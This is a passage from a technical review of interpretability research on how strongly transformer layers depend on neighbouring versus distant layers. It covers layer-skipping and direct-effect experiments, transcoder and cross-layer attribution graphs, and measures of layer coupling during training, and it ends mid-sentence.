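Late layers also add little compared with what is already in the residual stream. Csordás and colleagues found that the length of a layer's output relative to the stream drops sharply around the middle of the model and recovers only in the last few layers. If a layer's output is 5% as long as the rest of the stream and perpendicular to it, removing that output rotates the next layer's input by only about 3 degrees.

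A small effect from skipping a neighbour also doesn't rule out that the neighbour supplies more than its equal share of the input. For layer 71 an equal share is 1.4%, so even five times that would be only 7%. The effect is evidence about whether neighbours are necessary, which Knittel and Pfister left open. In the second half of Llama 3.1 70B, it is small enough to count against the strongest claim about adjacent layers, that later layers cannot work without them, at least when only one layer is missing at a time. A later section covers experiments that run neighbouring layers in parallel.

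By one measure, however, the second-half layers mattered as much for the model's prediction as earlier ones. Csordás and colleagues also compared the output probabilities with and without each layer, using the length of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. This is 0 if nothing changes and $\sqrt{2}$ if the model moves from certainty about one token to certainty about another. Since the measure is again a maximum, it shows that each late layer strongly affects at least one prediction in the sample, but the layer's average effect may be much smaller.

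Csordás and colleagues conclude that the layers in the second half make important but largely independent adjustments to the prediction. They supported this with the logit lens, which applies the model's final normalisation and output matrix to the residual stream after an intermediate layer to show what the model would predict if it stopped there. From about the middle of the model onwards, the five most likely tokens increasingly matched those of the final prediction. The match began to improve at about the depth where layers stopped having much influence on each other.

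### Effects on later tokens

In a variant of the experiment, Csordás and colleagues tested whether later tokens use a layer's results. They picked a random position in the text, skipped the layer only up to that position, and measured changes only after it. The layer works normally at the later positions, so any change there must have arrived through attention.

The difference between the halves became much larger. Skipping a second-half layer at earlier tokens had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens, apart from a few layers at the very top of the model. It also affected later predictions much less than skipping a first-half layer did. If a late layer computed an intermediate sum that the rest of a solution relied on, skipping it should have changed what followed.

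The architecture accounts for some of this, because late layers have fewer chances to influence later predictions. What layer 75 writes at one token can be read by only five layers at later tokens, while what layer 5 writes can be read by 75. But the map has a separate cell for each pair of layers, and the cells for late layers are dark even when paired with the few layers that could have read from them.

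Skipping a layer also removes the constant part of what it writes to the stream, so some of the large first-half effects may come from missing constants. Csordás and colleagues avoided this problem in another experiment by replacing the whole stream at one token, after a given layer, with the average stream for that depth. They then measured how much the predictions for the answer changed. When Llama 3.1 8B and 70B solved a simple arithmetic problem, every token of the problem mattered about equally until the middle of the model and very little after that. By then, the model had apparently moved the necessary information to the positions where it produced the answer. In the Qwen 3 models, the problem's tokens mattered for more of the depth.

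To test whether harder problems shift the work to later layers, Csordás and colleagues reduced each map to a single number, the depth score:

$$\text{depth score} = \frac{\sum_l l \, e_l}{\sum_l e_l}$$

Here $e_l$ is the importance of layer $l$, for instance its average effect on all later layers at later tokens. The depth score is the average layer number, weighted by importance. It did not rise with the difficulty level of competition maths problems or with the number of facts the model had to combine to answer a question. The division between influential early layers and less influential late ones therefore seems to be much the same for easy and hard inputs. The depth score does not measure how far a layer's effects reach, since a layer that strongly affects only the next layer can have the same average effect as one that weakly affects every later layer.

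### Other sizes and model families

The future-token maps of Llama 3.1 8B and 405B show the same division as those of the 70B model. The instruction-tuned 70B model shows it too, although tuning somewhat increased the effect of all layers on later predictions. The division is present but less marked in Qwen 3 8B and 14B. In the NeurIPS 2025 version of the paper, Csordás and colleagues extend the analysis to OLMo 2 and report that, in all three families, skipping a second-half layer has a much smaller effect than skipping a first-half layer.

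In Qwen 3 32B, as in the other models, late layers have little effect on later tokens. Unlike in the other models, its early layers also seem to make little use of what other early layers wrote at previous tokens. Information starts to move between tokens on a large scale only at around layer 40 of 64, and from then on all the earlier layers appear to matter. The map of direct effects shows a single layer that collects features from many previous layers and passes them to later tokens. This layer's dependencies are not local, because layers a few back and layers dozens back are both important to it.

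The same number of layers may also cover different amounts of computation in different models. Csordás and colleagues trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B to see which layers of the small model best predicted those of the large one. The best matches were at the same relative depth, which suggests that the larger model spreads similar computations over more layers. A dependency that spans three of the small model's 28 layers would then span about five of the large model's 48. Comparing models by layer distance alone could therefore make the deeper one look less local even if both carried out the same steps. They tested only one pair of models and call for checks on others.

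### Removing a write from one layer's input

To measure direct effects, Csordás and colleagues removed the source layer's contribution from the input of one later layer, without passing the change on to the layers after it. The formula printed in the preprint does not match this description, because it subtracts the entire residual stream entering the source layer instead of what that layer writes. With layer 10 as the source and layer 11 as the target, the formula would remove the embedding and the writes of layers 1 to 9 and leave only the write of layer 10, which is the reverse of the experiment described.

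The text supports the sensible reading, since the paper elsewhere defines a layer's contribution as the difference between the stream after the layer and the stream before it. Follow-up work that uses the same method agrees. Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025), in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, adopted the default settings of the original code and describe subtracting the stored contribution of the source from the stream fed into the target. In this notation, the altered input of layer $l$ is

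$$\tilde x_{l-1} = x_{l-1} - d_s, \qquad d_s = x_s - x_{s-1}$$

Only layer $l$ recomputes, and the relative change in its write has the same form as before.

The result is a direct effect, but it differs from Knittel and Pfister's in two ways. The method removes the whole write, including the constant part that mean ablation would keep, and the target layer recomputes its normalisation for the altered input. Suppose a write of length 6 is perpendicular to the rest of the stream, which has length 8. Removing the write shortens the full stream from 10 to 8, so normalisation makes everything that remains 25% larger than before. A target can therefore change even if it reads nothing from the source, and this effect will be greater for sources with long writes.

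Bright spots on the resulting maps mark pairs of layers in which the target builds directly on the source. When Csordás and colleagues measured only later tokens, the bright spots were sparse. They attribute these spots to mechanisms that span several layers and tokens, such as induction heads. An induction head depends on an earlier head that records, at each position, which token came before it. The earlier head must be in a lower layer, but not necessarily the one just below.

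### Distant links and the choice of a maximum

Csordás and colleagues remark that interacting layers are not necessarily close to each other. This rules out strict locality, in which only neighbouring layers interact, but nearby layers could still interact more on average.

An invented map for an 80-layer model shows why. The model has 79 pairs of adjacent layers and 1,830 pairs at least 20 layers apart. Suppose every adjacent pair has a direct effect of 0.3, while 40 of the distant pairs have an effect of 0.8 and the rest have 0.05. The 40 brightest spots on the map are then all far from the diagonal, yet distant pairs have an average effect of only 0.07, compared with 0.3 for adjacent pairs. Averaging a real map along each diagonal would show whether it has the same structure. Csordás and colleagues do not report such averages, so their direct-effect maps establish that some long links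 exist but not how strength changes with distance.

Taking the maximum over tokens makes long links even more prominent. For example, a nearby source might have a moderate effect on a target at every one of 1,000 tokens, while a distant source matters to that target at only one.

| Source | Change on 999 tokens | Change on the remaining token | Mean | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
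| Distant | 0.02 | 0.90 | 0.02 | 0.90 |

The near source is about fourteen times as influential as the distant one by the mean, but a third as influential by the maximum. The maximum also grows with the amount of text. A link that is active on one token in a thousand, independently from token to token, has an 86% chance of appearing at least once in 2,000 tokens but adds very little to the mean. If long links tend to be specialised and short ones are in constant use, a map of maxima will understate locality.

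Dividing by the length of the vector the target layer writes also distorts the result. A change of length 1 counts as 0.1 when the layer normally writes a vector of length 10, and as 1 when that vector has length 1. The maximum therefore tends to come from tokens on which the target layer was writing very little.

The maximum is a reasonable choice for the question Csordás and colleagues asked. It also strengthens their negative finding, because a low maximum means the effect was low on every token in the sample. The finding that second-half layers influence each other weakly is therefore more secure than any particular bright spot. But it comes from ten maths problems, so a link that other kinds of text require might not have appeared.

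### Models that grow during training

Kapl and colleagues applied the same interventions, again taking maxima, to models that gain layers during training. The training method, MIDAS, starts with a block of four layers and repeatedly inserts a copy of a middle block into the middle of the model. The copies diverge as training continues. The largest models had 24 layers and 1.7 billion parameters. The comparison model had the same final architecture and training data but had all its layers from the start.

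The grown models developed a pattern that repeats with each block of four layers. Apart from the earliest layers, skipping the second layer of a block disrupted the computation at later tokens most, and the largest change was often in the next layer, which is a strong dependence at distance one. But the direct-effect map shows that the third layer of each middle block also reads from almost all the layers before it. In a grown model, a layer's position within its block is therefore a better guide to its dependencies than distance is.

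Each source has a weaker direct effect on deeper blocks. Kapl and colleagues point out that these blocks can draw on more inputs at once. Each source's equal share is therefore smaller, and the decline could occur even if distance made no difference. The last block is more local, depending mostly on the output of the block just before it.

The comparison model has no such four-layer cycle. The two models differ only in how training built up their depth, so the architecture alone does not determine which layers depend on each other.

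### Interventions while a model reasons

Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Reasoning Process of Large Language Models*, used the same kind of intervention while models wrote out solutions to GSM8K problems. Their main model was Qwen3-8B-Base, and they repeated the work on two other sizes of Qwen 3, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B. They ran four versions of the experiment:

- skipping a layer throughout, both while the model read the problem and while it wrote the solution;
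- skipping it only while the model read the problem;
- subtracting its write from the input of one later layer, with the formula given above;
- repeating this subtraction for the later part of the generated text only.

They averaged over positions instead of taking the maximum, so their maps are a partial check on how much that choice matters. The direct-effect versions compute a relative change at each position and then average. As defined, the skipping versions average a layer's writes over the whole text before comparing the two runs. If skipping the source pushes the target's write one way at some tokens and the opposite way at others, the changes cancel and the source appears to have no influence.

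In all four versions, removing layers in the middle of the model caused the largest changes. The result for direct effects is the most informative about locality because it excludes indirect routes. There, removing the writes of a middle layer affected later layers more than removing the writes of a layer near either end. So for a target layer near the top, a source layer's influence first rises with distance and then falls. The source's depth fits this pattern better than its distance from the target does. But Zhang and colleagues do not report averages by distance, so there could also be a weaker local tendency.

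The emphasis on middle layers agrees only partly with the results for Llama 3.1 70B, where early layers were also highly influential. The two studies differ in models, in how they combine tokens, and in whether the model reads a given text or writes its own. Skipping a layer while the model writes may also change its words, and some of the measured change would then come from the new text. The direct-effect experiments avoid this because they alter the recorded activations of a normal run.

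The location of the influential layers varied by model. The sensitive region was narrow in Qwen3-4B and broader in Qwen3-14B, which fits the idea that deeper models spread the same stages over more layers. In Gemma 3 it was broader and more uneven, with several influential regions in the model's interior.

### Protein language models

Protein language models are transformers trained on sequences of amino acids, so they can be used to test whether the division between early and late layers is specific to human language. In *From Words to Amino Acids*, Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues (2026) ran the skip-a-layer experiment on 26 of these models from seven families, using 40 protein sequences. They measured the effects at positions where they had not skipped the layer and kept the largest.

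Many protein models are trained to predict hidden amino acids from the context on both sides, so the distinction between earlier and later tokens does not apply to them. For these models, Siji and colleagues hid 15% of the sequence, skipped the source layer at a random selection of hidden and visible positions, and measured the effect at the remaining hidden positions. As in the original version, only attention can carry the change from the skipped positions to the measured ones.

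In most model families, skipping early and middle layers strongly changed later computation, while skipping late layers had little effect. In ESM2, a widely used family, this difference was faint at 35 million parameters and clear from 150 million. At 15 billion, many of the layers in the second half had little effect on the layers after them. DPLM2, which can also represent a protein's three-dimensional structure, showed the same difference when given only structural information, so the pattern does not depend on amino-acid sequence input.

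Influence in these models therefore depends mainly on the depth of the source layer. The study provides little evidence about distance, because no version of the experiment isolates direct effects. Siji and colleagues also say they measure changes in later layers' hidden states. If they mean the residual stream rather than what each layer adds to it, a change that enters the stream once will persist through later layers unless one of them cancels it, and influence will seem to reach further than it does.

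Some families depart from the main pattern. The models that fill in hidden amino acids have a second region of low influence among their early layers. Siji and colleagues tentatively suggest that these layers refine features at each position before other positions use them. In ProGen3, the division does not sharpen as the models grow. ProGen3 models use a mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the feed-forward networks, and Siji and colleagues suggest that this sparsity may help later layers contribute more.

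ESM3 comes closest to reversing the pattern. Skipping layers in its first half has relatively little effect, and the most influential layers are around the middle and somewhat later. ESM3 accepts both amino-acid sequences and protein structures. Siji and colleagues gave it the same proteins in both forms and found that the internal representations were very similar over the first 60% of layers and diverged after that. They suggest that the early layers convert both inputs to a common format and that later layers do most of the computation for the prediction. If so, the location of the most influential layers depends on what a model has to do with its input first, and a division at the midpoint is not a fixed property of transformers.

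## Following learned features through attribution graphs

Many researchers prefer to trace learned features rather than the neurons and layers that the architecture supplies. These features are directions in a model's activations that a second network learns to pick out. A single neuron often responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) attribute this to superposition, in which a model spreads each concept over many neurons because it has more concepts to represent than neurons. When researchers trace features, the amount of locality depends heavily on how they build the dictionary, which is the list of features they use. One kind of dictionary produces chains of short links between neighbouring layers, while another replaces each of those chains with a single long link.

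### Transcoders and the attribution between two features

A transcoder is a wide, sparse substitute for one feed-forward sublayer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, built them for GPT-2 small and two Pythia models, the larger with 1.4 billion parameters. A transcoder receives the same input as the sublayer and learns to reproduce its output $m$ by minimising

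$$\lVert m - \hat m \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i c_i$$

where $\hat m$ is the transcoder's output and $c_i$ the activation of feature $i$. The second term penalises activation, so only a few features are active on any one token. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly it responds to the input, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Dunefsky and colleagues found a recognisable pattern in 41 of 50 random transcoder features from Pythia-410M. The tokens that most strongly drive one first-layer feature in GPT-2 small include "kowski" and "owsky", endings of Polish surnames.

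The attribution from a source feature $s$ to a feature $t$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$A_{s \to t} = c_s \, \langle u_s, w_t \rangle$$

Here $u_s$ is the source's decoder vector and $w_t$ is the target's encoder vector. A source with an activation of 3 and a dot product of 0.4 adds 1.2 to the target's input. The dot product is the same for every text, while the activation changes from token to token. The formula has the same form as the neuron-level decomposition, and neither includes distance.

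An attribution graph collects these values for one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues build graphs whose nodes are the active features, the token embeddings, the likely output tokens, and error nodes for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce. They hold the attention weights and the normalisation divisors at their original values, which makes every link linear, so the links into a feature add up to its pre-activation. They then prune the graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of links.

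In one example, an 18-layer research model completed the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". In the attribution graph, features for each word connected to features that promote its initial, and those connected to features that promote the whole acronym. The features for "Analytics" acted mostly through other features in the last five layers.

A link of this kind is not quite a direct effect, because information about "Analytics" can reach the end of the prompt only through an attention head. The graph treats everything that attention carries between two features as part of one link, so a link that spans ten layers may include an intermediate step in one of the layers between.

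### Chains of repeated features

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) points out that if every layer has its own dictionary, each dictionary may learn the same persistent feature again. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) give a hypothetical example in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*. Two features are present in five successive layers, and a third, computed from them, is present in the last three. Separate dictionaries would contain 13 features, while an ideal shared dictionary would contain three. Most of the arrows between the 13 only connect a feature to its own duplicate in the next layer. Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) write in *CLT-Forge* that these duplicates are part of the reason attribution graphs grow to hundreds of nodes.

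These short links can have two causes, depending on whether the features come from sparse autoencoders or transcoders. A sparse autoencoder describes the residual stream itself, so a feature appears at every layer where it is present, even if no layer has changed it since it was first written. In that case, the links between its copies show only that the residual stream carries it forward. A transcoder describes what a feed-forward sublayer writes, so if the same feature recurs in several transcoders, several sublayers have each written similar information.

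Ameisen and colleagues call the second case amplification. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", their per-layer transcoders produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features. Such repetition may occur because the residual stream grows with depth, so information becomes relatively weaker unless later layers strengthen it.

### Features that write to many layers

A cross-layer transcoder removes the duplicates by letting one feature write to many layers. Each feature still reads the stream at a single layer, but it has a separate decoder vector for that layer and for every later one. The reconstructed feed-forward output of layer $l$ is

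$$\hat m_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{k \to l}\, c_k$$

where $c_k$ lists the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, and $W_{k \to l}$ holds their decoder vectors for layer $l$. The attribution between two features now sums over all the layers in which the source writes before the target reads. In the Copenhagen example, the cross-layer transcoder replaced the whole chain with features in the first layer that has a feed-forward sublayer.

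Ameisen and colleagues compared per-layer transcoders with a cross-layer transcoder by calculating the average length of the paths from the embeddings to the output in graphs of the 18-layer model. They took the absolute value of each link, scaled the links into each node to sum to one, and weighted each path by the product of its links. For one prompt, an analogy about capital cities, the average path had 3.7 links with per-layer transcoders and 2.3 with the cross-layer transcoder, with 10 million features in each dictionary. Ameisen and colleagues also compared path lengths over a set of ordinary text prompts, and they count shorter paths among the main advantages of cross-layer transcoders.

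A path that stopped at each of the model's 17 feed-forward sublayers would have 18 links, far more than either figure. Each link spans about five layers on average when paths have 3.7 links, and about eight when they have 2.3. These averages include direct links from an embedding to the output, which span the whole model.

The per-layer figure may still understate the length of the chains, because it counts only paths that start at an embedding. For another prompt, these paths accounted for 37% of the influence on the output in the per-layer graph and 61% in the cross-layer graph. The rest came from paths that started at error nodes. A path with more links has more points at which an error node can interrupt it, so the average is more likely to leave out long chains.

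An invented example shows how five adjacent links can become one long link. Layer 1 detects the word "Copenhagen" and writes one unit of a Copenhagen direction. Layers 2 to 5 each read the amount present and add twice as much. Ignoring normalisation, a Denmark feature in layer 6 then reads a total of 81 units.

| Layer | Units read | Units written | Share of the Denmark feature's input | Source in per-layer graph | Source in cross-layer graph |
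|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 1 | 1% | layer 1 | layer 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2% | layer 2 | layer 1 |
| 3 | 3 | 6 | 7% | layer 3 | layer 1 |
| 4 | 9 | 18 | 22% | layer 4 | layer 1 |
| 5 | 27 | 54 | 67% | layer 5 | layer 1 |

In the per-layer graph, the strongest input to every feature comes from the layer just before it, so the main path has five links, each of distance one. The cross-layer graph has a single Copenhagen feature, which reads at layer 1 and writes 1, 2, 6, 18 and 54 units to the five layers. The Denmark feature receives all 81 units from it, at distance five. The adjacent layer therefore supplies 67% of the Denmark feature's input in the per-layer graph and none in the cross-layer graph, although the residual stream is identical in both.

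Measured locality can therefore depend partly on the choice of unit. A per-layer graph shows which layer delivered a piece of information, while a cross-layer graph shows where the model first computed it. Experiments that remove a layer's write avoid this ambiguity, because removing layer 5's write takes away 54 of the 81 units regardless of the dictionary. Knittel and Pfister's map would record this chain as local, even though everything in it derives from layer 1. No experiment has measured how much of their pattern comes from such chains.

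In a larger model, too, features from earlier layers can account for much of what late layers write. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder on the 36-layer Qwen3-8B-Base. They allowed 360 active features per token, and training determined how these were divided among the layers. Most of layers 10 to 22 received 12 to 14 features each, while the last layer received fewer than one on average, because earlier features supplied part of its output. However, the reconstruction was worse in each of the last nine layers than in a version that gave every layer ten features, by up to 2.2 percentage points of the variance.

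### How many layers a feature spans

A crosscoder is a dictionary that reads the residual stream at several layers together and describes all of them with one set of features. Lindsey and colleagues trained a single crosscoder on all 18 layers of a model and measured the norm of each feature's decoder vector at each layer. For most features, the norm peaked at one layer and fell on either side. The decline was often gradual, and many features kept a substantial norm across most or all of the model.

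Lindsey and colleagues also tried restricting each feature to a window of adjacent layers. The crosscoder's loss improved fairly steadily as they widened the window from one layer to all 18. If features typically lasted four or five layers, the improvement should have levelled off at about that width, but it never did.

Decoder lengths may overstate how many layers matter to a feature. Demou, Koromilas and colleagues (2026), in *fmxcoders*, trained crosscoders on eight sites in the middle layers of four models, from GPT-2 small to Gemma 2 2B. They measured a feature's span by adding up its values over the eight layers and dividing by the largest, which gives 1 if everything is in one layer and 8 if all layers are equal. In Pythia-410M, the average span was above 7 when the values were decoder lengths, but only about 2 when each value was the change in the feature's activation after that layer's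 input was set to zero.

The lower figure reflects the layers the crosscoder relies on, and it may need only one of several neighbouring layers that contain the same information. Demou and colleagues roughly doubled the figure without changing the language model, by linking the crosscoder's weights across layers and hiding random layers from it during training. The number of layers a feature seems to span therefore depends partly on the crosscoder. It also varies widely between features. In the modified crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, a feature for US states and cities scored 6.9, while one that detects digits scored 1.0.

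Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, found much less persistence. They trained one sparse autoencoder on all layers, mostly in Pythia models, but applied it to each layer separately. On any single token, most features were active at only one layer, and that layer varied from token to token, whereas the researchers had expected features to switch on at some layer and remain active afterwards. The variance in the layers where a feature was active was only about 1 to 10% as large on one token as over all tokens.

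The two dictionaries define persistence differently. A crosscoder lets a feature's direction change from layer to layer, whereas Lawson and colleagues' dictionary keeps it fixed. Lindsey and colleagues found that directions drift substantially even where a feature stays strong. In a fixed-direction dictionary, a feature that rotates would look like one feature ending and another beginning. This may not be the whole explanation, because Lawson and colleagues obtained similar results after transforming each layer's stream to be closer to the final layer's format. The drift also suggests that the layers rewrite many persistent features, since information that simply stayed in the stream would keep its direction.

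### Steps that a cross-layer graph can skip

Collapsing a chain loses little if the layers only strengthen what is already there, but it misleads if one of them uses an earlier layer's result to compute something new. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) argues that training encourages the collapse in both cases.

Its clearest evidence is a small network with hand-set weights that computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where XOR is true if exactly one of two inputs is true. Four neurons in the first layer detect the two ways the inputs in each pair can differ, and one neuron in the second layer combines their results. Cutting the connection between the layers breaks the network. Yet a cross-layer transcoder reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without any active features in the second layer. Its first-layer features formed a lookup table that wrote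 the final answer directly, so its description of the network omitted a real dependency between adjacent layers.

The sparsity penalty favours this solution. The penalty on an active feature usually depends on the length of its concatenated decoder vectors. If one feature writes a vector of length 1 to each of nine layers, the concatenated length is 3, the square root of nine, whereas nine separate features that each write one such vector have a total length of 9. The penalty is therefore smaller when an early feature supplies later results than when new features become active where the model computes them.

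The network has only 16 possible inputs, so a lookup table is unusually easy. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* offers preliminary evidence from real language models. In GPT-2 small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while per-layer transcoders had similar numbers in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all of the cross-layer features' contribution to the top-scoring token came from the first two layers, while all layers contributed comparably with per-layer transcoders. The two sets of Gemma transcoders came from different developers, so differences in training may explain some of this difference. The two kinds of transcoder describe these models differently, but nobody knows the models' true circuits, so the results can't establish which description is right.

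Ameisen and colleagues found a likely case of skipping in their Copenhagen example. In the per-layer graph, the Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and the Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other. These interactions do not appear in the cross-layer graph.

Interventions do not easily show which graph is correct. When Ameisen and colleagues changed a feature in the model and held attention fixed, the direct links were almost certain to pass the test, because the change travelled through the same weights that define those links. The effects on features further along were more informative. One layer after the intervention, the predicted and actual changes had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the errors compounded over later layers. Per-layer transcoders had broadly similar values. So the tests are weakest for effects many layers away, which matter most for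 judging long-range dependence.

*Unfaithful Circuits* suggests another way to distinguish repeated features from separate steps. If a later layer uses an earlier layer's output to write in a roughly perpendicular direction, the earlier output is a separate step and should stay in the graph. By this test, one could merge repeated Copenhagen features but would probably have to keep the step from Copenhagen to Denmark. The test gives no sharp boundary when a feature's direction changes gradually.

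Similar caution applies to long links in other cross-layer graphs. In *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, Harrasse, Draye and colleagues (2026) trained models on five languages and found a small set of late-layer features that indicate the language and read from early-layer features and token embeddings. By intervening on these late features, they could suppress one language and substitute another. This confirms that the late features influence the output language, but not that they read the early layers directly.

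### The induction circuit

The induction circuit is a clear case of a layer that depends on a specific earlier layer, because an induction head uses the output of a previous-token head below it. In an example from Ameisen and colleagues, a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later stops just after another "Aunt". The previous-token head has recorded, at the position of "Sally", that the preceding token was "Aunt". At the second "Aunt", the induction head attends to the position with this record, which it could not otherwise find, and raises the score of "Sally" as the next token.

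In a two-layer model, the two heads can only be one layer apart. GPT-2 small has more layers, and in the circuit that Wang and colleagues mapped for completing sentences about Mary and John, the previous-token heads are in the third and fifth layers and the main induction heads are in the sixth and seventh. They are one to four layers apart, with an average of 2.5. Choosing at random among all the layers before each induction head would give an average of 3.25. The heads are slightly closer than that, but four pairs are too few to show a preference for nearby layers.

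Attribution graphs omit this dependency with either kind of transcoder because they take the attention weights as given. When Ameisen and colleagues traced the "Aunt Sally" prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku, the graph linked features for the word "Sally" to features that promote "Sally" as the next token, but it did not show why the model attended to that position. Path lengths in these graphs therefore reflect how content moves through the model, but not the computations that determine where each head attends.

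## How ties between neighbouring layers form during training

A transformer starts training with random weights, so a neuron's input weights initially align no better with the previous layer's output vectors than with those of a much earlier layer. A map like Knittel and Pfister's, made at this stage, would show roughly equal shares for all source layers. Any preference for recent layers that comes from alignment must therefore develop during training.

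Two studies looked for ties between layers in checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at different stages of training. *Transformer Block Coupling and Its Correlation with Generalization in LLMs* (Aubry, Meng and colleagues, 2025) examined whether layers come to act along the same directions. *Functional Depth Is Learned* (Kim and Lim, 2026) measured how much of what a layer writes depends on the previous layer having already written.

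### The directions along which a layer acts

For small changes around a given input, a layer behaves almost like a matrix. This matrix is the layer's Jacobian, which contains the rate at which each entry of the write changes with each entry of the input:

$$J_l = \frac{\partial d_l}{\partial x_{l-1}}$$

The Jacobian $J_l$ here is the derivative of only the write $d_l$. The derivative of the whole stream after the layer would be $I + J_l$, and the identity matrix $I$, which is the same for every layer, would make layers seem more alike than they are. Aubry and colleagues compared layers using the Jacobian at a single token position. It shows how a token's own stream affects what the layer writes at that position, but not how changes at other positions affect it.

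A singular value decomposition splits the Jacobian into separate directions:

$$J_l = U_l S_l V_l^\top$$

The columns of $V_l$ are input directions, the columns of $U_l$ are output directions, and the diagonal of $S_l$ holds the singular values. A small change along the first input direction changes the layer's write along the first output direction by that amount times the first singular value, which is the largest. The layer responds most strongly to the top few input directions.

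To compare layer $l$ with another layer $l'$, Aubry and colleagues apply the Jacobian of $l$ to the top $K$ directions of $l'$:

$$A = U_{l',K}^\top\, J_l\, V_{l',K}, \qquad c_K = 1 - \frac{\lVert A - S_{l,K} \rVert_F}{\sum_{k \le K} s_k}$$

Here $s_k$ are the singular values of layer $l$, $S_{l,K}$ is the diagonal matrix of the $K$ largest, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If the two layers share their top directions, $A$ equals $S_{l,K}$ and the coupling score $c_K$ is 1.

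The score stays above zero even for unrelated layers. If the singular values are 3 and 1 and the directions do not overlap, $A$ is zero and the score is $1 - \sqrt{10}/4$, or 0.21. With ten equal singular values and still no overlap, it is 0.68. A score is therefore informative only when compared with an untrained model's score or read alongside $A$.

Aubry and colleagues found that in trained models, $A$ had a visible diagonal and small entries elsewhere for pairs of different layers. In untrained models, this pattern appeared only when they compared a layer with itself. In Pythia 6.9B and 12B, two open models with public checkpoints, average coupling started low and rose throughout training.

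They also mapped coupling between all pairs of layers in Pythia 12B at steps 1, 4,000 and 143,000. Coupling became strongest between adjacent layers, a pattern they call "a layer-wise locality in the interactions". This is direct evidence that a form of locality develops during training. However, the map shows coupling strength as line opacity, and the paper gives no averages by distance between layers, so it is unclear how steeply coupling falls with distance.

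Aubry and colleagues measured how strongly each layer is coupled to all the others and found that the pattern over depth differs between model families. In Llama models, coupling rises towards the middle layers and then declines, with a slight increase at the end. In Gemma models, it starts relatively high and declines steadily.

### Why neighbours become alike

Li and Papyan (2024), in *Residual Alignment*, had already found this kind of alignment in image-recognition networks. It emerged only during training, and it did not occur in networks without skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged and make a residual stream possible. But the alignment appeared in almost every pair of layers they plotted, including non-adjacent pairs, so skip connections do not necessarily make it local.

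Jeong, Paeng and Suh (2026), in *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks*, attribute the similarity between neighbouring layers to the gradients used to train them. These gradients pass backwards from the output. With a skip connection, the gradient at a layer's input is the gradient at its output plus a correction from that layer, so neighbouring layers receive similar gradients.

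To study how ties between neighbouring layers form, researchers compared the leading input directions of adjacent layers in a 16-layer network trained to recognise handwritten digits. Before the first update, the average cosine between these directions was 0.95 for the gradients but only 0.04 for the weights, about what would be expected by chance. By the end of training, the cosine for the weights had risen to 0.96. Without skip connections, it reached at most 0.36.

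Skip connections alone were not enough. When Jeong and colleagues kept them but removed the nonlinear function, the cosine reached only 0.26. Without a nonlinear function, a network can rotate the internal coordinates of one layer relative to the next without changing its output, so nothing keeps the directions aligned.

This account could also explain why coupling is strongest between adjacent layers. Each layer adds its own correction to the gradient, so the gradients that two layers receive should differ more when more layers separate them. Jeong and colleagues report cosines only for adjacent layers, so their results do not test this prediction.

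### Similar directions and supplied input

Coupling shows that two layers act along similar directions, but not that one supplies the other's input. The score compares the two layers' input directions with each other, and their output directions with each other. For the earlier layer to supply the later one, its output directions must match the later layer's input directions, which the score does not compare.

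For example, suppose layers 5 and 6 both read a direction $a$ and write a perpendicular direction $b$. They are perfectly coupled, but layer 6 reads nothing that layer 5 writes. If layer 6 instead reads $b$ and writes a third direction perpendicular to both, it depends directly on layer 5, but the coupling score for their top directions is zero.

One of the two properties can also be strong in a trained network while the other is weak. In a version of the digit network that used the tanh function, Jeong and colleagues found a cosine of 0.85 between the leading input directions of adjacent layers, but only 0.15 between one layer's leading output direction and the next layer's leading input direction.

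Fernando and Guitchounts (2026), in *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream*, measured the match between outputs and inputs in large language models. They took the 64 leading output directions of each layer's Jacobian and calculated their average overlap with the 64 leading input directions of the next:

$$\frac{1}{64}\,\lVert U_{l,64}^\top V_{l+1,64} \rVert_F^2$$

The overlap is 1 if both sets span the same space and about 0.016, the chance level, for random directions in a stream with 4,096 dimensions. In OLMo 3 7B, the overlap was at chance before training and averaged 0.060 at the end, with values of 0.09 to 0.15 between roughly the seventh and fifteenth of its 32 layers. In Llama 3.1 8B, the average after training was 0.019, barely above chance. Training can strengthen the match between a layer's outputs and the next layer's inputs, but not to the same degree in every model.

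A strongly coupled pair would also pass information along if each layer wrote in the directions it reads, but in Llama 3.1 8B the overlap between a layer's leading input and output directions stayed below about 0.2 at every depth. Fernando and Guitchounts ran each layer on one token in isolation, so their measurements exclude anything attention would have brought in from other positions. They also did not compare distant layers.

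### The part of a write that needs the previous layer

Kim and Lim measure dependence by comparing what a layer writes with and without the layer before it. Let $g_i(x)$ be what layer $i$ writes when its input is $x$, and let layer $j$ come directly after it. In a normal run, layer $j$ receives $x + g_i(x)$. Without layer $i$, it would receive $x$. The difference between the two writes is

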